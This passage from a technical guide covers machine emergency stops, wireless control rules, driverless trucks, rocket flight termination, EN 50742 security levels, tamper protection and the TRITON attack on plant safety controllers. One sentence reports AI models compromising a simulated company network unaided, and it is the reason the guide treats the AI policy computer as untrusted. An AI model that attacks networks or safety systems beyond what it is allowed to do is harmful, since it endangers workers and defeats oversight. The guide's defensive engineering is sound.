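- a button that changes colour by lighting up when it is active
- a cover that closes over an inactive button, automatically where practicable
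- proper storage for units that are not in use

Storing the units is the cheapest option, but it works only if people put them away. A lit button is better for a supervisor who carries the unit all day. It is also harder to build than it looks, because the light becomes part of the safety function. If the button lights up red while the link is down, somebody may press it expecting the machine to stop, and it won't.

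IFA's *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019) sets out how reliably the light on a handheld unit must show whether its emergency stop button is active. Monitoring for an inactive button that looks active must be as reliable as the emergency stop itself. Monitoring for an active button that looks inactive may be one performance level lower, but must be at least PL c, because the operator might not use the button but would not be relying on it. Detecting either fault must trigger the emergency stop.

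For a vehicle with a PL d stop, that means PL d for the first fault and PL c for the second. The unit also needs a two-way link, because it can confirm that the vehicle is receiving its messages only if the vehicle sends a reply.

IFA allows the lower level only because a handheld unit is mainly for its operator and supplements the fixed buttons on the machine. If somebody mounts the unit on a wall, bystanders will treat it as a fixed button, so both faults then need the higher level. The light must also be visible from 5 metres away instead of 1.

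The draft of IEC 62745 also says that an emergency stop on a cableless unit must not be the machine's only one. It requires at least PL c with Category 3, or SIL 1 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, for every safety function of the system, so a single-channel design is not enough even if it reaches PL c. National committees finished voting on the draft in February 2026, and the European listing gives June 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2017 edition remains current.

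The standard covers only links between an operator's controls and a machine. It does not cover a light curtain that signals a robot by radio, so the designer has to rely on the general standards for safety communication.

### European rules on remote control and supervision

Under the Machinery Regulation, a wireless connection that fails, is faulty, or comes back after an interruption must not lead to a hazardous situation. In these cases the machine must not start unexpectedly, and the rule that nothing may block a stop command still applies.

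The European Union's general rules on stopping machines, including the emergency-stop clause, do not apply to the travelling function of mobile machines, which has separate rules. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if it receives no "validation signal" within a specified time. The last condition means that the machine legally needs continuing permission to travel. The Regulation lets the manufacturer choose the time limit but requires the manufacturer to justify it in the risk assessment.

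Autonomous mobile machines, such as the warehouse vehicles, have a supervisor instead of a driver. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, but the machine must send an alert when a dangerous situation needs attention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active, so supervisors should expect the fleet to stop if the control room loses its connection to it.

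The supervisor may only do three things remotely: stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The system must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. This condition is sensible for starting, but read literally it also covers stopping, so a camera failure would disable the remote stop just when the supervisor could no longer see what was happening. A careful manufacturer would make the machine stop automatically when the camera fails.

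Under the Regulation, the machine's own control system must perform the safety functions, even while it is carrying out a remote order, so manufacturers can't rely on the supervisor for safety. The machine must also work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. If the supervisor tells a vehicle to move to a safe position and a worker is standing in the way, the vehicle must stop despite the order.

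### Driverless mining trucks

Driverless trucks carry ore in open-pit mines, and the largest weigh several hundred tonnes when loaded. Mines usually keep people out of the area where the trucks drive. People who have to enter typically carry a radio device that can stop nearby trucks. The trucks also stop if they lose contact with the control network.

Permission to run suits these trucks because spring-applied brakes can make them fail-passive, even on a slope. Signal coverage is difficult to maintain because a pit is several kilometres across and its shape changes with digging. A truck that passes behind a new wall of rock may lose the signal for many seconds.

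A truck travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and braking at 2 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop, and a two-second timeout before braking adds another 28. A mine can accept this if nobody is within that distance, and the long timeout prevents many false stops. But if the link failed when a surveyor was 60 metres ahead, the truck would not stop in time, so it also needs its own obstacle detection that works without the link.

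The radio stop also has to reach the right trucks. If it halts the whole mine, people may hesitate to press it because of the cost. If it halts only nearby trucks, it has to identify them, and an error in a truck's position could leave the most dangerous one moving.

### Rocket flight termination

If a rocket strays toward populated areas, a flight termination system shuts down its engines or breaks it up with explosives. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watches the rocket's path and sends the command by radio.

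Rocket flight is one of the few cases where a stop command makes more sense than permission to run. A rocket cannot pause in mid-flight, and a false stop destroys it and scatters debris. If signal losses clustered as in the warehouse example, a receiver that acted after four misses would destroy the rocket within the first two minutes on average. Some test vehicles end their flight when they lose the signal, but launch rockets have generally needed an explicit command.

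The designers then have to make sure the command gets through. They fit duplicate receivers with their own batteries, place the antennas so that at least one works at any angle, and use powerful transmitters on the ground. They also protect the command with secret codes, because a forged command would be as destructive as a false alarm.

Many newer rockets no longer depend on a radio link. They carry an independent computer that compares the rocket's position and speed with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and ends the flight if the rocket crosses them. SpaceX's Falcon 9 has flown with such a system since 2017. Like the packing arm's speed monitor, the system uses fixed limits. It removes both the radio delay and the safety officer's reaction time.

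An onboard stop system still needs an effective way to stop the machine. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the onboard system detected that the rocket was off course and fired its explosives as designed, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

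## Protecting the stop against faults and tampering

Besides forging a radio message, an attacker can change the stop itself, for example by raising the speed monitor's limit, loading a different program into the safety PLC or bridging a contact with a piece of wire. A technician can weaken the packing arm's stop just as much by accidentally restoring last year's settings.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

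Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation, "Protection against corruption", covers both accidental and deliberate changes. In it, the European Union requires the following:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical to the machine's compliance with the safety requirements, and protect them adequately.
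- Hardware that carries signals for connecting to that software, or gaining access to it, needs the same protection.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software, its configuration and that hardware, whether legitimate or not.

Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". A log must record interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is sold. The log must cover five years from each upload, and national authorities can ask to see it.

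A worker who bridges a stop button's contacts may fall outside both sections, since the worker is not a third party and the button's wires give no access to software. Designers should still plan for such tampering because people often bypass safeguards.

### Security levels in EN 50742

The European Union does not define "adequately". CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, is writing EN 50742 to fill that gap. The December 2025 draft covers hardware, software and data that could affect a machine's safety, from development to decommissioning. It excludes machines installed before its publication, the user's role, and the external systems that connect to a machine.

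The designer starts from the ordinary risk assessment and then looks for ways someone could undermine the protective measures. According to CENELEC, a vulnerability cannot create a new hazard and can only weaken the protection against existing ones. This is true of the packing arm in that the hazard is always a moving arm. But the risk assessment assumes that dangerous movements happen by accident, whereas an attacker who controls the arm could wait until a worker leans in.

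Designers assess how likely an attack on the machine is to succeed, based on the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure. They may not assume that nobody will attempt one, because CENELEC considers the probability of an attempt unpredictable. Each safety function then gets a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3.

| Level | When it applies | Check of software and settings | Check of messages | Check of new safety software |
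|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | The safety system is completely isolated | None | None | None |
| SRSL1 | An attack could succeed only in very specific circumstances | At start-up, for example with a checksum | For changes | None |
| SRSL2 | An attack has a reasonable chance of success | At start-up and periodically | For changes | Signature or equivalent at installation |
| SRSL3 | An attack is likely or almost certain to succeed, for example over the internet | Cryptographic, at start-up and periodically | Cryptographic, for changes and replays | Signature or equivalent at installation |

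If the possible injury is reversible, the designer may choose a lower level in some cases. The packing arm can fracture a skull, so this exception doesn't apply to it. Its emergency stop could be SRSL0 if it uses only a hardwired safety relay. The speed monitor might need SRSL2 if it runs in a safety PLC on the warehouse network, and SRSL3 if the arm's maker can reach that PLC over the internet.

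Manufacturers can instead follow IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. CENELEC's draft selects requirements from it, mostly at security level 2 of 4. Level 2 means protection against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources and general skills. The draft selects no confidentiality requirements, which is reasonable because reading the arm's speed limit does not enable an attacker to hurt anyone.

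CENELEC treats the two routes as equally valid, but they can lead to different protection. A machine connected to the internet needs cryptographic checks at SRSL3, while the selection from IEC 62443 stays at level 2 however exposed the machine is. A manufacturer who takes the IEC 62443 route should therefore check whether the machine needs more protection based on the threat assessment.

### A legal duty without a finished standard

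IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported on 5 October 2026 that the final draft of EN 50742 was still out for vote. CENELEC had not yet published the standard, so it could not be harmonised. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the plan in April was to publish the standard in October and cite it in the Official Journal before January 2027. Until it is cited there, a machine that follows EN 50742 gets no presumption of conformity.

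The delay may affect makers of safety PLCs more than the builder of the packing arm. The Regulation lists logic units for safety functions in Annex I, Part B, and their makers can avoid using a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Certificates issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire, but the European Commission expects products to meet the new requirements too, if necessary with a supplementary certificate that covers only the new requirements.

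In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), four industry associations ask the Commission to postpone these requirements to December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's general law on the security of digital products, begins to apply. They argue that this would spare manufacturers from doing the same work twice and give small companies time to find experts. They estimate the cost at more than one million euros per platform architecture, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation objects that companies that have not prepared since the rules were announced would not prepare if given more time.

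The Commission said in April that it did not foresee a delay, and none of the amendments that IBF Solutions lists up to July 2026 introduces one. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation. In *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, Stein and Sonnenburg (2025) expected the guide by January 2027 at the latest and described it as the interpretation of the Regulation, but the Commission calls it purely supportive and non-binding.

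Most of the defences a stop needs are well established. The associations are right that manufacturers lack a finished standard, but a builder can apply these defences without waiting for one.

### What people can change, and how to protect it

The safety relay detects a bridge across one of the stop button's two contacts the next time someone presses the button. If both contacts are bridged, the relay receives the same signal as from an unpressed button, and the fault is discovered only when someone presses the button and the arm keeps moving. Locked cabinets and fixed ducting make bridging harder. From SRSL1 upward, CENELEC also requires a way to detect physical tampering, such as a seal that breaks. The person who tests the button each week should also inspect the seals, since a broken seal reveals tampering only if somebody looks at it.

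**Settings.** In the earlier example, the arm travelled at most 0.35 metres after exceeding the speed monitor's limit of 1 metre per second. If someone raises the limit to 2 metres per second, that distance doubles to 0.7 metres, and a position limit that was far enough from the walkway is now too close.

A checksum over all the safety settings can reveal a change to any of them. The engineer records the checksum when the arm passes its acceptance test, and anyone can later compare it with the one the safety PLC displays. The PLC also checks the settings itself, but a corrupted setting can go unnoticed until the next check. If the arm restarts once a month and the PLC checks only at start-up, that takes about two weeks on average. If the PLC checks every hour, it takes an average of half an hour.

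Someone who can change the settings can often change the stored checksum too, so detecting deliberate changes requires a copy kept elsewhere or a cryptographic check with a secret key. The PLC should also reject values outside a fixed range, as CENELEC requires from level SRSL1 upward. This protects against mistakes by authorised engineers, such as typing 10 instead of 1.0.

Firmware is the built-in software of a safety PLC or drive. Its maker can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of each new version and sign that fingerprint with a private key that never leaves the company. The device holds only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so someone who takes the device apart cannot use the key to forge an update.

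At SRSL3, the device must also have secure boot, which cryptographically verifies the software at every start. If the check fails, the device either stays in a safe state or returns to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version is riskier because old firmware may have a known flaw even if its signature is valid. Staying stopped is the better choice for the packing arm.

Many safety PLCs have a physical key switch. With the key in the run position, the PLC should accept no new program, even over the network, so an attacker would need someone in the warehouse to turn the key. This protection is lost if an engineer leaves the key in the program position to avoid walking back to the switch. The builder can prevent this by wiring the switch so that the arm runs in automatic mode only when the key is in the run position. The switch should use hardware to block program changes, because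 altered firmware could ignore a switch that it only reads as an input.

The laptop that engineers use to program the safety PLC may hold every password and permission an attacker needs. CENELEC counts service tools as external systems, so the standard covers the machine's connection to the laptop but not the laptop itself. The warehouse has to protect the laptop, preferably by using it for nothing else and keeping it off other networks. After each update, a second engineer should compare the checksum on the PLC's own display with that of the approved program, because a corrupted laptop could show the expected checksum even if the PLC is running a different program.

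CENELEC's draft requires the intervention log to record the type of each intervention, its place in the sequence of events, and any deletion of the log. The record must be kept for at least five years. The draft doesn't require the name of the person who made the change, and the log may omit attempts that changed nothing. The builder should record both, because repeated failed logins are a useful warning. Keeping a copy on a separate computer preserves the record if someone erases the original.

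The draft limits the log to safety software, safety settings and a few related items, so a new packing policy would not need an entry if it cannot affect the stop. Section 1.1.9 refers more broadly to changes to "the software installed on the machinery". Recording every new policy takes almost no effort and avoids disputes over whether it needs an entry. It also helps engineers find out later whether the arm began tripping its speed monitor after a particular round of training.

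The learning controller needs a signal when the arm has stopped, but it never needs to send anything to the safety PLC. A read-only permission in software is weak protection because someone who takes over the right account can change it. A signalling contact on the safety relay lets the controller read the relay's state but gives it no physical way to send anything back. For larger amounts of data, a builder can use a data diode, typically an optical link with a transmitter on the safety side and only a receiver on the other.

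IEC 62443 divides a control system into zones, groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, the controlled links between zones. The safety PLC and its programming laptop belong in one zone, and the computer that runs the policy belongs in another. The designer should treat the policy's computer as untrusted, because the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that AI models had compromised a simulated company network unaided, though the network had no active defenders.

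### The TRITON attack

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These Schneider Electric controllers were meant to shut the plant down if the process became dangerous. According to FireEye, a security company that investigated the case, the attackers gained remote access to an engineering workstation and used it to load malicious software, now called TRITON, onto the controllers.

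The attack was discovered because it unintentionally shut the plant down. Each controller runs its program on redundant processors and checks that they agree. FireEye found that the program code failed this check, so the controllers went to their safe state and stopped the plant. In 2022, the US Department of Justice unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence research institute. The department described two emergency shutdowns and alleged that the attackers had designed the software to keep the safety system from working, which could have led to explosions or releases of toxic gas.

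The comparison between processors is a defence against hardware faults, and the plant was lucky that it also exposed the attack. If the attackers had put the same working code on every processor, the comparison would have found no difference, and the plant could have kept running without the protection its operators believed they had. Redundancy can miss such an attack just as it can miss a programming mistake that both channels share.

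Schneider Electric said the controllers' key switches were in the program position at the time. With the keys in the run position, the attackers could not have reprogrammed the controllers in this way. Schneider Electric advised an alarm whenever a key is in the program position. FireEye recommended keeping the keys out of that position except during planned changes, and checking them regularly. It also advised separating the safety network from other networks, keeping the engineering workstation off those networks, and sending data out of the safety system only through one-way links.

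People who worked on the response later said that plant staff mistook the first shutdown for an equipment fault and restarted the plant. Warehouse staff could easily make the same mistake if a packing arm stopped with an unexplained error in the safety PLC. Before anyone resets the PLC, an engineer should compare its checksums with the approved ones and read the log.

A packing arm may rely on the same kind of device as the petrochemical plant, a programmable safety controller that engineers access over a network. The arm is a far less attractive target than the plant was, but the precautions cost little on a single arm.

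### Where safety and security conflict

Security engineers want to install a patch as soon as somebody finds a flaw, while safety engineers want to leave an approved system alone. A safety PLC's certificate applies to particular firmware versions, so the PLC's maker has to assess the patched version and the machine's builder has to repeat at least some of the tests. If that takes three months, the arm runs with a known flaw in the meantime. Machines can last 20 years or more, so this will happen many times.

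Under the law, a patch that the manufacturer foresaw or planned does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not trigger the associated duties. A manufacturer should therefore plan for security updates in the original risk assessment. The builder can also put a separate gateway between the safety PLC and the network. Engineers can patch the gateway within days without changing the safety program, and can disconnect it while they wait for new PLC firmware.

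Security measures can also slow the stop down. CENELEC's draft requires that they not impair functional safety, and gives encryption that lengthens the response time as an example of such impairment. If a measure added 20 milliseconds, an arm moving at 2 metres per second would travel 4 centimetres farther. The authentication code in Beuster and colleagues' radio tests added only 0.36 milliseconds, which at that speed adds less than a millimetre. The conflict is therefore often small, but the designer still has to measure the delay on the actual hardware.

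A good stop halts the machine in response to almost any disturbance, so an attacker who cannot keep the packing arm running can still halt it by jamming a radio link or corrupting a message. For a fenced arm this is mainly a commercial problem, and section 1.1.9 concerns only hazardous situations. But if stopping can make a two-legged robot fall or a gripper drop its load, a malicious stop is hazardous, and the manufacturer has to protect against it as well.

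Limiting how many arms an attacker can stop at once is safer than making the arms ignore some disturbances, because real faults can cause the same disturbances. If 20 arms share one safety network, one corrupted device may halt them all, whereas separate networks would limit the stoppage to a few. The safety PLC should also record the reason for each stop so that staff can find the source quickly.

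A hardwired circuit avoids most of these problems. A simple safety relay has no program to alter and needs no security patches, and an attacker has to come to the cabinet with a tool. But the relay keeps no record of who pressed a button, when someone last tested the stop or how long a contact has been bridged. A safety PLC can report all of this, but it does so over the same kind of connection that an attacker might use.

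The people most likely to disable an emergency stop are workers on site. The safety professionals in DGUV's survey estimated that safeguards are bypassed on more than a quarter of machines. Publicly known attacks on safety controllers are very rare, so a relay that keeps no records protects against the less common threat. However, remote attacks matter more as a fleet grows, because one attack can reach every machine with the same firmware in one night, while a worker with a piece of wire disables the stop on one machine at a time.

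The packing arm can use both a hardwired relay and a safety PLC. The emergency stop button can act through the relay, so that no change to the PLC's program can disable it, while the speed monitor runs in the PLC. Spare signalling contacts on the button and the relay can feed a separate recorder that has no connection back to the circuit. If the button is supposed to be tested weekly but the recorder shows no press for two weeks, either nobody is doing the tests or something is wrong with the button.
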